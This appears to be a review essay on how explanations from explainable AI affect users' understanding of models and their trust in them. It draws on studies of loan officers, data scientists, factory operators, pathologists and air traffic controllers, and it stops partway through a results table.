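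Each person judged 32 cases. They made a first prediction, saw the model's, and then made a final one. The model was confident about some cases and unsure about others. One group saw no explanations, and the others each saw one of these:

- feature importance, which shows how much each fact matters to the model in general;
- feature contribution, which is a feature attribution for the prediction in question;
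- nearest neighbours, which are similar past cases;
- counterfactuals, which show changes that would reverse the prediction.

Wang and Yin looked for three benefits: better understanding of the model, better recognition of its uncertainty, and better-calibrated trust. They tested people's understanding with factual questions and also asked them to rate it themselves. They classified trust as appropriate, too high or too low.

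On the tree task, many of the explanations produced none of the three benefits. On the reoffending task, the more familiar of the two, feature contributions produced more of them than the other explanations did. A longer study, *Effects of Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, added a more complex model and found that feature contributions still had this advantage on the reoffending task.

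One would expect this if explanations help people by letting them compare the model's reasoning with their own. Someone who reads that a defendant's previous convictions raised the predicted risk can consider whether that is reasonable, but few people have an opinion on how much a hillside's slope should count towards a prediction of spruce. Jacovi and colleagues' condition for intrinsic trust would then explain why the same kind of chart was more useful on one task than on the other.

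But the two tasks also differ in other ways, such as how much people care about the outcome and how strongly they already feel about it. Knowledge was not randomly assigned, so it may not explain the difference. Feature contributions also don't always help on topics people know something about, as Bansal and colleagues' highlighted reviews showed. Similarly, *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2021) reports that participants had some ability to tell when an AI was right, but explanations did not significantly change it.

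### When ratings of understanding and trust rise together

Many people find the charts that XAI methods produce hard to read. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, tested whether having a language model explain the charts helps. They recruited 128 people online and showed them charts from seven scenarios, including credit risk, heart attacks and faulty circuit boards. Everyone saw all seven charts twice, once without an explanation and once with one by GPT-5.6 Sol, and the researchers randomised which came first.

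After each chart, participants rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that they understood how the model worked and that they trusted its prediction. With the text, the average rating rose by 0.35 points for understanding, from 3.61 to 3.96, and by 0.26 for trust, from 3.76 to 4.01. An earlier study of 63 people, which used explanations by the older GPT-4o, found slightly larger increases.

Truss and colleagues then used a mediation analysis to see how much of the increase in trust went along with the increase in understanding. It has three steps:

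1. Measure how much the text raised rated understanding. This was 0.351 points.
2. Measure how much trust tended to rise with each extra point of understanding. This was 0.682 points.
3. Multiply the two, which gives 0.239, and compare the result with the total increase in trust, which was 0.255.

This leaves only 0.016 points of the increase in trust unexplained, an amount that could easily be due to chance. The result is consistent with the text increasing people's trust in the predictions by making them feel that they understood the model.

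The same result would appear if something else raised both ratings. The researchers controlled whether people saw the text, but not how much they understood. Someone who found the text impressive may have given higher ratings on both questions. Trust might also make people feel that they understand. Ventura and colleagues' participants gave similar answers to three different questions about an AI, so these two ratings may also partly measure the same general impression.

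Information about accuracy in the text may have contributed. The researchers told the language model to include any relevant improvements in accuracy from the original studies. For the circuit boards, it wrote that charts of this kind had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. That improvement is a reason to trust the system but doesn't explain how it works, and participants who saw the chart alone weren't told about it. The circuit-board scenario was also one of the two with the largest increases in both ratings.

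The ratings can't show whether people understood more, because nobody had to predict what a model would do or spot a mistake. Chromik and colleagues found that people rated their own understanding lower after being tested on it. Truss and colleagues say that the text may have created an illusion of understanding, and they recommend testing comprehension, error detection and reliance in high-stakes settings. A fluent text could raise the ratings even if the chart misrepresents the model or the text misrepresents the chart.

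The ratings also don't measure whether the extra trust was deserved. A rise from 3.76 to 4.01 is an improvement if people had trusted the predictions too little, but a problem if they had already trusted them too much. As a better test, Jacovi and colleagues suggest measuring people's trust, secretly making the model better or worse, and measuring their trust again. The more their trust rises or falls with the model's quality, the more of it was warranted. The language model's text would only be persuasive if it raised trust by 0.26 points even for a deliberately broken model.

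People who had used XAI tools least gained the most on both ratings. They may have found the charts hardest to read and so had the most to learn, but Truss and colleagues also consider that participants may have been overconfident. Trust ratings, however, rose more among people who frequently used AI in everyday life. These comparisons rely on self-reports, and 59% of participants said they used XAI tools at least weekly. This is surprisingly high for people recruited from the general public, and some may have counted ordinary chatbots.

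### What the combined studies measure

In *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, Atf and Lewis (2025) combined the results of 90 studies and found a statistically significant but moderate positive correlation between how explainable an AI system was and how much its users trusted it.

The analysis measures how much people trusted a system, not whether the system deserved it, so a stronger correlation would not necessarily mean better-calibrated trust. Suppose explanations raised trust in every good system and lowered it by the same amount in every bad one. They would be calibrating trust very well, but a meta-analysis with equal numbers of good and bad systems would find no overall effect. It would find a much stronger correlation if explanations raised trust in every system, good or bad.

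A newer meta-analysis, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), examines how well people perform rather than how much they trust. Performance matters more to a bank than trust scores from a questionnaire, but as Bansal and colleagues pointed out, it can improve without better calibration. To find out across many studies whether explanations calibrate trust, researchers would need each study to report separately how often people accepted right and wrong advice.

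## What machine-learning knowledge changes

A bank that wants its loan officers to rely on the lending network more appropriately could teach them machine learning, or hire officers who already know it. Whether either would help depends on what that knowledge changes. Researchers have argued for three answers, or taken them for granted:

- Knowledge changes what people want. An officer who knows machine learning wants to understand the network, while one who doesn't wants reasons to trust it.
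- Knowledge changes only which explanations work. Both officers want the same things, but only one of them can read a chart of Shapley values.
- Knowledge protects people from misplaced trust. An officer who has seen models go wrong is harder to impress.

Knowledge can't both change what people want and leave it alone, but it could protect them in either case.

Paterakis and colleagues come close to saying that machine-learning knowledge changes what people want. They sort users by AI competence into data scientists, data analysts and domain experts, and list 112 questions to cover what these groups need to know. They also say that an explanation's level of detail should match a person's expertise, but that would make sense even if everyone wanted the same thing.

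### What people ask for

Research on automated machine learning (AutoML) suggests that data scientists care whether they can trust a model, so knowing machine learning does not appear to make people want understanding instead of trust. AutoML software builds models with little human help by trying many combinations of methods and settings and keeping what predicts best. A data scientist who uses it is in a similar position to a loan officer, because both have to decide whether to rely on a result that software produced.

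Drozdal, Dass and colleagues (2020), in *Trust in AutoML*, asked what information makes data scientists willing to use a model built by automated machine learning (AutoML). They first watched four computer science graduate students try four commercial tools. All four students wanted to see more of what the software was doing, and one would not use a tool because its workings were unclear. In a later experiment, extra information about the data and how the software had processed it raised ratings of both trust and understanding. Data scientists considered the model's performance measures the most important information for deciding whether to trust it.

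People who know machine learning also want to be able to trust a model, which is partly why they want to understand it. This leaves open whether people who don't know machine learning want to understand models just as much.

In *XAutoML* (Zöller, Titov and colleagues, 2022), 36 participants each ranked 24 cards, such as "View statistics of input data", by how important the information was for trusting a model that AutoML software had built. Of the participants, 44% called themselves data scientists, 31% domain experts and 25% AutoML researchers.

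The groups mostly agreed. Nearly everyone put the model's performance first, and explanations of its behaviour came next. Only eight cards produced a significant difference between any two groups, usually because the AutoML researchers cared more about how the software had searched for a model. The paper's table of these differences has just one between domain experts and data scientists: the domain experts were more interested in what the columns of data meant. (The text mentions a few more, such as domain experts' lack of interest in a model's technical settings.)

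With only 36 people, Zöller and colleagues could easily have missed moderate differences. They also asked only about trust, so the rankings can't show whether some people would rather have understood the model. But if people with and without machine-learning knowledge needed very different information to trust a model, the rankings should have differed more than they did.

### Reasons, actions and unlabelled numbers

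An experiment with robots offers better evidence that knowledge affects what people want. *The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2021) compared 96 undergraduates on an AI course at an American university with 83 people from a crowdwork site who had no knowledge of AI or programming. The students had recently sat exams on reinforcement learning, the method used to train the robots.

Participants imagined that they were stranded on another planet and depended on a robot to fetch food across a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava. They watched videos of three robots succeeding and failing. The robots took exactly the same steps and differed only in how they explained them:

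- one gave reasons in ordinary language, for example that it had to wait for a gap between the boulders;
- one only stated its action, such as "I will stand still";
- one displayed five unlabelled numbers.

Participants then ranked the robots, without ties, on five qualities and explained each ranking in writing. Both groups ranked the robot that gave reasons highest overall. The students clearly preferred it to the other two on every quality, while the people without AI knowledge clearly preferred it to the action-stating robot only on friendliness.

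The groups differed more over the other two robots. The table shows which of these each group ranked higher:

| | Students on the AI course | People without AI knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that it can do the task | No clear preference | Action-stating robot |
| Intelligence | Numbers robot | No clear preference |
| Understandability | Action-stating robot | Action-stating robot |
| Willingness to give it a second chance | No clear preference | Action-stating robot |
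| Friendliness | Action-stating robot | Action-stating robot |

The students therefore thought that the numbers robot was harder to understand than the action-stating robot but more intelligent.

### What the numbers meant

The numbers were Q-values. A Q-value is the robot's estimate of how much reward it will eventually collect if it takes a particular action in its current situation. The robot learns these estimates by trial and error, and after each step it updates the one it has just used:

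Q(*s*, *a*) ← Q(*s*, *a*) + α[*r* + γ max Q(*s*′, *a*′) − Q(*s*, *a*)]

Here *s* is the situation, *a* the action, *r* the immediate reward and *s*′ the next situation. The robot looks up the best value available in *s*′ and multiplies it by γ, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. It then adds *r* to get a new estimate, and α sets how far the old estimate moves towards the new one.

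After training, the robot takes the action with the highest Q-value. In one scene, the highest of the five Q-values was 2.07 and the next highest was 1.33. The action-stating robot made the same move and said it would stand still, so 2.07 was presumably the value of standing still.

Someone who knew all this could tell which action had the highest value, and by how much, but not why. A low value for moving right might reflect a boulder in the next square or lava ten steps later. The update rule combines everything that might happen into one number, and the robot keeps no record of what went into it.

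Participants had to guess what the numbers meant, because Ehsan and colleagues didn't tell them that the numbers were Q-values or which number belonged to which action. Although the students had recently studied the method that produced the numbers, only a small minority worked out that the robot took the action with the highest number, and even fewer guessed that the numbers had to do with reward.

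### Why both groups gave the numbers credit

The students tended to take numbers as a sign of mathematics, and mathematics as a sign of a sound method. One wrote that the robot "clearly had an algorithm that worked", even though all three robots used the same algorithm and participants had watched all three fail. Students also expected that they could later use the numbers to find out what had gone wrong and fix it, and some connected this with their training as engineers.

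Some people without AI knowledge took the numbers as evidence of intelligence for nearly the opposite reason. One explained, "Because I could not understand [the robot's] output, I deemed it to be intelligent". Others thought numbers were more precise than words. This group valued the robot that stated its actions because it announced a move and then made it, which they took as a sign that it was working properly.

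These comments are some of the best evidence that knowledge changes what people want. The students wanted to diagnose the robot, which requires understanding, while the others wanted to be reassured that it was behaving normally, which is closer to trust. But participants were justifying rankings they had just made, and the two groups had different options, since someone who can't imagine debugging a robot is unlikely to ask for the means to do it.

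Ehsan and colleagues call both groups' faith in the numbers unwarranted, which seems a little harsh on the students. Q-values determine what the robot does, and an engineer with a list of the actions could learn something from them, whereas "I will stand still" adds nothing to a video of a robot standing still. The students had reason to think the numbers potentially useful, but not to infer that this robot was more capable than the others.

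Both groups should perhaps have been more suspicious of the robot that gave reasons. A language program wrote its explanations in the style of a person thinking aloud while doing the task. They were plausible, but nothing guaranteed that they matched what the robot had computed. Even the students, who knew about AI, ranked this robot best overall, although its explanations had the weakest connection to its decisions.

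The main result on intelligence also doesn't prove that the groups saw the numbers robot differently. The students ranked it above the action-stating robot, while the other group had no clear preference. But when Ehsan and colleagues compared the two groups' intelligence rankings of the numbers robot directly, the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.178). The students did rank it significantly higher than the other group did on confidence, understandability and second chances.

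The experiment also cannot show that AI knowledge caused the differences. The groups were similar in age and level of education, but one came from a university course and the other from a crowdwork site, and they may have differed in how they used technology. Undergraduates may also read numbers differently from engineers with years of practice. Participants only ranked the robots and never had to decide whether to rely on one, so the experiment does not show whether they would have done so.

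### The same tool for people with different knowledge

Ehsan and colleagues describe an ethnographic study that offers some evidence that machine-learning knowledge changes only which explanations work. Business analysts and data scientists looked at the same accuracy score. The analysts used it to judge the model good or bad, while the data scientists thought about what kinds of errors lay behind it. Both groups wanted to know how good the model was, but the data scientists learned more from the score.

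Zöller and colleagues tested something similar with the same 36 people who had ranked the cards. They built a tool that explains AutoML in many ways at once, from simple performance figures to diagrams of how the software searched for a model. Participants first looked at the sparse output that such software normally gives, then worked through tasks with the new tool. At each stage they rated their agreement with several statements from 1 to 5. The table gives the average ratings before and after they used the tool:

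| | Domain experts | Data scientists | AutoML researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| I understand what the model does | 3.05 → 4.32 | 2.77 → 4.42 | 3.11 → 4.11 |
| I have an idea what happened during the search | 2.84 → 3.37 | 2.88 → 4.19 | 3.00 → 4.11 |
| I would trust a model built this way | 2.74 → 3.89 | 2.85 → 4.12 | 3.00 → 4.22 |

All three groups felt that they understood the model much better, but they relied on different information. People without machine-learning knowledge mainly used the performance figures and a global surrogate, a simple model that approximates the complicated one across all its inputs. Experienced people paid less attention to these and looked at which algorithms the model contained.

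The groups differed most on the search. Domain experts' ratings rose by 0.53, less than half as much as the others'. Zöller and colleagues report that people with little or no machine-learning knowledge gained only minor insights into the search. Some said they didn't know enough mathematics, which fits the view that knowledge determines which explanations work. Others said they weren't interested, which fits the view that knowledge changes what people want.

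Trust rose by similar amounts in all three groups, by 1.15 points among domain experts and by 1.27 and 1.22 in the other two. So domain experts came to trust models built this way without learning much about how the software had built them. That may have been reasonable, because they could check the finished model's performance and compare its behaviour with what they knew of the field.

These comparisons probably understate how much machine-learning knowledge matters. Zöller and colleagues counted anyone who claimed domain expertise as a domain expert, including people who also knew machine learning, and 55% of participants had at least two kinds of expertise. All participants saw the ordinary output before the new tool, so some of the improvement may have come from spending longer on the problem.

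The ratings may also overstate how well people with little machine-learning knowledge understand the model. People with less knowledge tended to rate their understanding higher (a correlation of −0.33). When interviewers asked what the model did, they repeated what it was for, and they remained convinced that they understood it even when challenged. A loan officer could likewise say that the network "predicts who will repay" and feel that this was a full explanation. With 36 people, a correlation of this size is barely distinguishable from chance, but it may be a reason for caution about Truss and colleagues' finding that people who had used explanation tools least gained most in rated understanding.

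Knowing machine learning doesn't guarantee that someone will understand an explanation. *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021) describes interviews with ten machine-learning practitioners who tried a new explanation tool. Most could use it to answer questions, but they struggled with background concepts such as prior class probabilities (how likely each outcome is before considering the specific case). The paper recommends tutorials even for experienced practitioners.

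### Data scientists who misread their own tools

If machine-learning knowledge protects people from misplaced trust, data scientists should be good at noticing when something is wrong with a model. Kaur, Nori and colleagues tested this in *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020) by planting faults in a well-known census dataset used to train models that predict who earns more than $50,000 a year.

For one fault, the researchers changed the ages of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average in the data. Any model trained on this data would learn that 38-year-olds were unusually likely to earn a lot, and a chart of the model's behaviour would have a spike at that age. Data scientists encounter this problem in practice because people often fill in missing values with the average.

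Eleven data scientists at a large technology company examined the data and a model using either SHAP or a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each input, so that each curve shows what its input does. The researchers counted any expression of confusion or suspicion as noticing a problem. Even so, participants noticed only about 2.5 of the six problems on average, and only four of the 11 questioned the spike. One participant who saw the spike said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." On average, participants rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

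Some participants trusted the tools because they were popular and publicly available. These are reasonable signs that software works, but they are not evidence that a particular model is sound.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience. About half saw charts in which the researchers had rearranged the input names so that the least important inputs appeared to be the most important. This group was less confident that the model was reasonable, but about as willing to put it to use as those who saw the correct charts. Only 18.3% of all respondents rated the model's readiness as low. When asked what the scores in an explanation of a single prediction represented, 5.6% answered accurately, and more than half did not understand the chart at all.

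More experience helped somewhat. People who had used machine learning for longer were better at reading values off the charts and less willing to use the model, and they were right to hesitate given the planted faults. But experience correlated only weakly with doubts about the explanations (−0.17) and about the model (−0.27), accounting for roughly 3% and 7% of the variation. Kaur and colleagues had not planned these analyses in advance. Two participants went against the trend. One, with two months' experience, worried about the spike in age, while another, with four years' experience, saw the rearranged charts and found no warning signs.

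Experience could even do harm. Most people who favoured using the model paid little attention to the explanations and relied on intuition from earlier projects, where models with similar performance figures had worked well.

The survey had no group without machine-learning experience, so it can't show whether such people would have done worse. Because every model had been trained on faulty data, anyone who was generally reluctant to use models would have looked discerning. To tell good judgement from general caution, researchers would also have to test whether experienced people accept sound models. Still, the results do rule out experience being a strong protection against trusting faulty models. Kaur (2024) later wrote that studies of both practitioners and lay users had found that people misused and over-trusted tools of this kind.

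### AI literacy and enthusiasm for AI

Research on the general public usually measures AI literacy, which is broader than machine-learning knowledge. It includes recognising AI, knowing roughly how it works, using it and judging its output.

In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) compared countries and ran six further studies, and found that people who knew less about AI were typically more receptive to it, meaning more interested in having it do things for them. Their four surveys found that people expect the opposite.

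Tully and colleagues attribute this to a sense of magic. People who know little about AI are more likely to feel awe when it does something that seems to require human qualities. The link with knowledge was different for tasks that don't seem to require those qualities. Differences in how capable or ethical people thought AI was did not explain the result. Some participants in Ehsan and colleagues' experiment reacted similarly to the unlabelled numbers, although the students, who knew more, were also impressed.

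This gives only limited support to the idea that knowledge protects people, because wanting to use AI is different from accepting its mistakes, and people who found AI magical did not seem to want it because they thought it more capable. The finding does matter for building trust, since Tully and colleagues suggest that explaining AI may make it less appealing and that companies may benefit from keeping some of the magic. On that view, a company would have a commercial reason to leave its customers ignorant, whereas a bank that wanted its officers to catch errors would want them to understand AI.

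Some research measures trust more directly. Verí's *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026) reviews tests and questionnaires about AI, including a 2026 test that Klein-Avraham and colleagues tried out on 800 Israeli adults. People who knew more about generative AI's place in society, or had more epistemic knowledge (roughly, knowledge of what would justify believing a claim), trusted it less. Neither kind of knowledge is the same as knowing how to build a model, and lower trust isn't necessarily better calibrated.

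Teaching may help more if it focuses on how people use AI. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that an AI literacy workshop improved how students managed their use of a language model in a science task. The students' ratings of their own knowledge and attitudes hardly changed, and these ratings did not predict how students interacted with the model or how well they did.

### How researchers measure knowledge

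All of these results depend on deciding who knows machine learning. Researchers mainly do this by job title or course, by asking people to rate themselves, or by giving them a test.

Job titles are easy to collect but are an imprecise measure of machine-learning knowledge. Many of Zöller and colleagues' participants found it difficult to choose one of three roles. Ehsan and colleagues measured knowledge with a short test, self-ratings and a question about AI classes, and recruited only people at the two extremes. This made the groups clearly different, but the comparison can't show whether a little knowledge makes a difference, which a bank considering a two-day course for its officers would want to know.

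AI literacy is most commonly measured by self-rating. A 2024 review, which Verí builds on, found 16 AI literacy scales, 13 of which asked people to rate themselves. Verí combined three studies that had given the same people both a self-rating questionnaire and a test. The correlations between the two were 0.21, 0.04 and 0.05, with a combined estimate of 0.055 (plausible range −0.05 to 0.16), so self-ratings barely predicted test scores. All three studies came from one research programme and used versions of the same questionnaire, so other questionnaires might predict scores better. But two of the studies also compared their test with another test and found correlations of 0.58 and 0.59, which suggests that the tests have something in common that the self-ratings miss.

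*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) suggests one reason why people might misjudge themselves. With AI's help, a novice can produce work that looks like an expert's, so you can no longer tell from the work's quality how much the person knows. The paper's two experiments, with 246 and 452 people, used logic problems like those in the American law-school admission test. In the first, people with access to a language model scored about three points above the usual standard but overestimated their scores by about four points. The weakest performers usually overestimate themselves the most, but with AI this pattern shrank or disappeared. Someone who gets good results from a chatbot could easily make a similar mistake about how much they know about AI.

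This makes studies that rely on self-ratings hard to interpret. In *User Characteristics in Explainable AI*, Nimmo, Constantinides and colleagues (2024) asked whether age, gender, personality or previous experience with AI affects how people respond to explanations. In their study, 149 people spent 20 minutes checking the decisions of an AI that flagged offensive comments. LIME highlighted the ten words that had mattered most to each decision, and participants could correct the system. They then completed a trust questionnaire, rated their understanding, and took a 12-question test on how the system worked.

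Previous experience with AI did not predict how much people engaged with the system, how well they understood it or thought they did, or how much they trusted it. The only clear effects were on the test, where older people and people more open to new ideas scored lower. Nimmo and colleagues conclude that lay users may be more alike than different, and they question whether tailoring explanations to such fine distinctions is worthwhile.

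That may be true of lay users, but the study provides little evidence about experts because it included none. Participants rated their own experience from 0 to 10. About 95% of the ratings were between 1 and 4, and none was above 6. The study therefore compared people who thought they knew very little with people who thought they knew slightly more. It would probably have found no effect of experience even if data scientists responded to the same explanations quite differently.

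In the study, users' ratings of their own understanding were unrelated to their test scores (a correlation of 0.01). Their trust rose slightly with how well they thought they understood the system (0.20), but not with their test scores (0.03).

Tests of AI knowledge avoid the problems of self-rating but have one of their own, which is that a short test may be unreliable, like the five-question one that Ventura and colleagues used. Reliability runs from 0 to 1 and indicates how much of the variation in scores reflects real differences between people, as opposed to luck and the choice of questions. An unreliable test makes any connection with trust look weaker than it is:

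observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the test × reliability of the trust measure)

Suppose the true correlation between machine-learning knowledge and trust is −0.30. If the trust questionnaire has a reliability of 0.9 and the knowledge test has a reliability of 0.4, researchers should expect to observe a correlation of only −0.18. They would need about 240 people for a four-in-five chance of detecting a correlation that size, compared with about 85 for −0.30. A study of 100 people would probably fail to detect it and might report that knowledge makes no difference.

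Verí lists two better tests, one with 12 questions and a reliability of 0.71 and one with 20 questions and a reliability of 0.80. With the longer test, the correlation in the example would be about −0.25. In the study that introduced the longer test, scores predicted people's performance on tasks with generative AI better than their self-rated skill with ChatGPT did.

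## How the task and the workplace change what operators need

Most of the experiments on machine-learning knowledge gave all participants the same task. At work, a data scientist and a machine operator differ not only in what they know but also in what job they do, how fast they do it, and whom they answer to. Any of these differences could explain why they ask for different explanations.

### An assistant for plastics extrusion

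In *Learning Classifier Systems for Self-Explaining Socio-Technical-Systems*, Heider, Stegherr and colleagues (2022) describe interviews with staff at REHAU, a German manufacturer of plastic products, about an AI assistant the company was planning. REHAU wanted to try it first in a plant that makes edge bands, the strips that cover the cut edges of furniture boards.

An extruder melts plastic granules and forces the soft mass into shape. If the pressure is right, the product comes out the right size. Operators control the pressure with eight adjustable settings, and sensors measure other conditions, mainly temperatures inside the machine. The settings affect pressure in highly non-linear ways, so the effect of turning one up depends on its current value. Choosing the right settings takes experience, which a company can lose when operators retire.

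Heider and colleagues proposed a learning classifier system, a set of if-then rules that software learns from past production. Each rule has a condition, such as a range for every input, and a simple model that predicts the pressure when the condition holds. The software finds good conditions through a search that imitates evolution. It also estimates each rule's accuracy, so the assistant can warn operators when its advice is likely to be poor.

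When several rules apply at once, the system combines their predictions. In an invented example, one rule predicts a pressure of 180 bar and is typically off by 2 bar, while another predicts 186 bar and is typically off by 6. If the system weights rules in inverse proportion to their errors, the first counts three times as much as the second, and the combined prediction is (3 × 180 + 186)/4 = 181.5 bar. An operator could follow this calculation as long as only a few rules apply.

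REHAU could use the assistant at four levels of autonomy:

1. It predicts the product quality that the operator's chosen settings will give.
2. It suggests settings and predicts their quality.
3. It chooses the settings and asks the operator to confirm them.
4. It adjusts the machine automatically while the operator supervises.

### What each role would want

Heider and colleagues held a pilot interview with the director responsible for factory automation, then four main interviews of about 45 minutes each. The table summarises what the main interviewees said about each role:

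| Role | Kind of explanation | How much of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Two or three sentences, on request, perhaps with pictures; no graphs or formulas | Only the rules that apply now, at most about four |
| Team leader | Text and some graphs | Only the rules that apply now |
| Production manager | High-level dashboards | Overall performance |
| Process engineer | In-depth explanations in several forms | All of it, so at most 15 to 20 rules |
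| Data scientist | In-depth explanations, including formulas | Ideally all of it, but rigorous testing could take its place |

The process engineers understand extrusion better than anyone else in the plant, and although machine learning is not their job, they would want to study the entire model. They have to find out why production went wrong, and they hope the rules will teach them something about the process that would justify changing the hardware.

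The two data specialists also preferred a transparent model, but they would use an opaque one if it performed substantially better and was thoroughly tested. So the people who knew most about machine learning were relatively willing to use a model they couldn't see inside. This is the opposite of what we would expect if such knowledge made people want understanding instead of trust.

Their knowledge probably explains part of this willingness, because a data scientist can judge whether a test was good. Heider and colleagues note that test results are hard to convey to people without that training, who may have to take a colleague's word that the model works.

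Participants in a more recent manufacturing study, *Using Large Language Models and Knowledge Graphs to Improve the Interpretability* (2026), also preferred short explanations, with a summary first and more detail only if they asked for it. Those in the role of developers rated the explanations higher and more consistently than those in the role of workers, who were sometimes confused by unexplained terms.

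### Experience on the machine

Operators' needs also depended on how long they had worked with the machines. One interviewee, who had started at REHAU as an operator, said that new operators are grateful for any help, including explanations. People with more than ten years' experience rarely need to consult anyone. However, three of the four interviewees thought that very experienced people might want more in-depth explanations than the average operator, because they would need convincing or would want to know how the model had found something they had missed. Two thought that whether someone would ask for an explanation at all depended more on attitude and motivation than on experience.

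Heider and colleagues describe two uses for these explanations. An operator who already has a good mental model of the machine can check whether the advice is plausible, which affects trust. A newcomer can use the same explanations to build a mental model, which serves the goal of understanding. Experience on the machine may therefore change which goal an explanation serves, even if neither operator knows any machine learning. Experience may also change the risk, since a newcomer who learns from a bad rule is unlikely to notice that it is wrong.

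Operators' needs also seemed to differ between the two plants in the study. Edge-band operators would apparently want explanations much more often than operators in the window division, who would mostly ask when something had gone wrong. In the window division, one person sometimes runs several production lines and presumably has less time to read.

This is thin evidence, because only one interviewee came from the window division and none of the four was working as an operator. Two had previously been operators, and the other two worked with data. Such people can be wrong about what others want, as the director was in the pilot interview when he expected only data scientists to want to analyse the entire model. The main interviews contradicted this. The assistant also did not exist yet, so even accurate answers would describe only what people expected to want.

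### Model builders need trust too

For *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020) interviewed 22 practitioners, most of them data scientists, from 20 companies. Like the data scientists Drozdal and colleagues studied, nearly all of them mentioned the need to trust a model, and many said debugging was essential to gaining confidence in their own models.

Many also used explanations to persuade colleagues, and said this often took priority. One data scientist in finance gave internal auditors plots and other information to pass on to their superiors. As the auditors came to trust the work, the team gained more freedom to choose types of model.

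The auditors in this example may have had good reason for their trust. But a few participants implied that including explanations could reassure people as a sign of diligence, regardless of what the explanations said. Another worried that colleagues who see everyone else trusting AI tend to go along with it and build further systems on top. Suresh and colleagues leave persuasion out of their framework, but it was a large part of why builders in these companies wanted explanations.

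Mougan, Kanellos and Gottron (2021) describe similar needs in *Desiderata for Explainable AI in statistical production systems*, based on their projects at the European Central Bank. Data scientists there build trust in a model by checking that it uses meaningful inputs and has not learned spurious patterns. The finance and statistics experts who act on its recommendations come to trust it by running it alongside the existing process until they have seen it do at least as well.

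### What pathologists wanted to know

Winter and Wilcox (2019), in *Hello AI*, interviewed 21 pathologists before, during and after showing them a neural network's predictions about prostate cancer. The pathologists wanted to know the tool's general strengths and limitations, its medical point of view, and what its designers had optimised it for, far more than they wanted the reasons for any one prediction. They compared this to knowing a colleague whose second opinion they seek. For example, a doctor who knows that a colleague tends to grade cancers severely can allow for it.

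This is functional understanding, which the pathologists wanted so that they would know when to rely on the tool. Such understanding was surprisingly hard to provide. *Onboarding Materials as Cross-functional Boundary Objects for Developing AI Assistants* (Cai, Winter and colleagues, 2021) describes how the tool's developers tried to write an introduction for its users. The usual accuracy figures were little help, because pathologists didn't know their own error rates on the same kinds of case and so couldn't tell when the tool was likely to do better than they would.

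The developers therefore compared the tool's mistakes with those of general pathologists. They found that the tool was particularly good at distinguishing the mildest grade of prostate cancer from the next one up, which pathologists sometimes confuse. They advised pathologists who were unsure between the two grades to consider the tool's answer carefully if it chose the milder one. After a study in which 20 pathologists used the tool, participants said this advice was the most useful part of the introduction.

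The introduction also had to cover mistakes that no human would make, such as marking half of a gland as cancerous and the other half as healthy. A pathologist who hadn't been warned about such mistakes might give up on a tool that was reliable in most other cases.

Some of the information the pathologists asked for did not exist. For example, they wanted to know how well the tool performed on crushed tissue, but this could not be calculated because nobody had labelled which samples were crushed. A feature attribution could not have provided this information. The study found that the tool improved pathologists' grading, but everyone had received the introduction, so it is unclear how much the introduction contributed.

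### Air traffic controllers

Air traffic controllers have long worked with imperfect software. Procter and Rouncefield (2025), in *Trustworthy AI*, observed controllers in two British operations rooms and spoke with 12 of them. Their current tools warn of aircraft that may come too close together. One controller said at least half of the conflicts a tool flagged were never real. Another estimated that 90% of what a tool did was "spot on" and said they were careful in situations where it had misled them before.

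Controllers learn these weak spots by using the tools and comparing notes with colleagues on the same shift. Procter and Rouncefield conclude that a tool can be useful without being completely trustworthy if controllers recognise when to doubt it. This ability resembles what Lee and See call specificity, and the controllers seem to have acquired it on the job, without studying how the software worked. But the percentages are personal impressions, and the study did not test whether the controllers were right about where the tools fail.

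In a follow-up study, *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026), controllers were shown two experimental AI agents directing simulated traffic. The display marked which other aircraft each agent was taking into account. Controllers noticed that one agent was treating a faster aircraft as a risk to a slower one ahead, although the gap was closing at only 12 knots. At that speed, it would take 25 minutes to close by five nautical miles, the minimum horizontal separation, so the controllers could judge that the agent was overcautious.

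Seeing the agents' reasoning helped controllers decide whether to trust them, but they could still distrust a safe, easily understood agent if they considered the way it controlled traffic unprofessional. These findings are preliminary, and Procter and colleagues do not report how many controllers took part.

In *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues (2026) report a more controlled study in a French simulator, with 11 experienced controllers and 10 students near the end of their training. An AI proposed how to keep aircraft apart. One display showed only its solution, and the other added a heatmap of safe and dangerous alternatives.

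Brain recordings indicated that participants had a lower mental workload with the heatmap, and they were also more willing to use the tool. Neither effect differed detectably between the experienced controllers and the students. Both effects were only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.034 and 0.048), and the heatmap accounted for less than 2% of the variation in workload.

In the interviews, however, the experienced controllers ultimately favoured the plain display and worried that the heatmap would clutter the screen and hide critical information. Participants thought the heatmap more valuable for training and planning than for live traffic. Perhaps people who liked it in a simulator would not want it at work. The study compared participants by their experience of air traffic control and did not measure their knowledge of AI. It also did not establish whether the heatmap helped anyone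 recognise a bad solution.

### Whether the operator can check the answer

Differences between these tasks help explain why people wanted different things. One of the most important differences is whether operators can check an answer themselves.

Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) ran two experiments for *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*. In the first, conducted in 2021, 48 workers at a Siemens factory in Switzerland each inspected 200 photographs of circuit boards with the help of an AI's quality score. Some, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap of suspected defects. The circuit-board accuracy figures in Truss and colleagues' study came from this experiment. Later, 113 American radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 X-rays, again with either a score alone or a score and a heatmap.

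| | Followed correct AI predictions | Overruled wrong AI predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Factory workers, score only | 93.5% | 86.4% |
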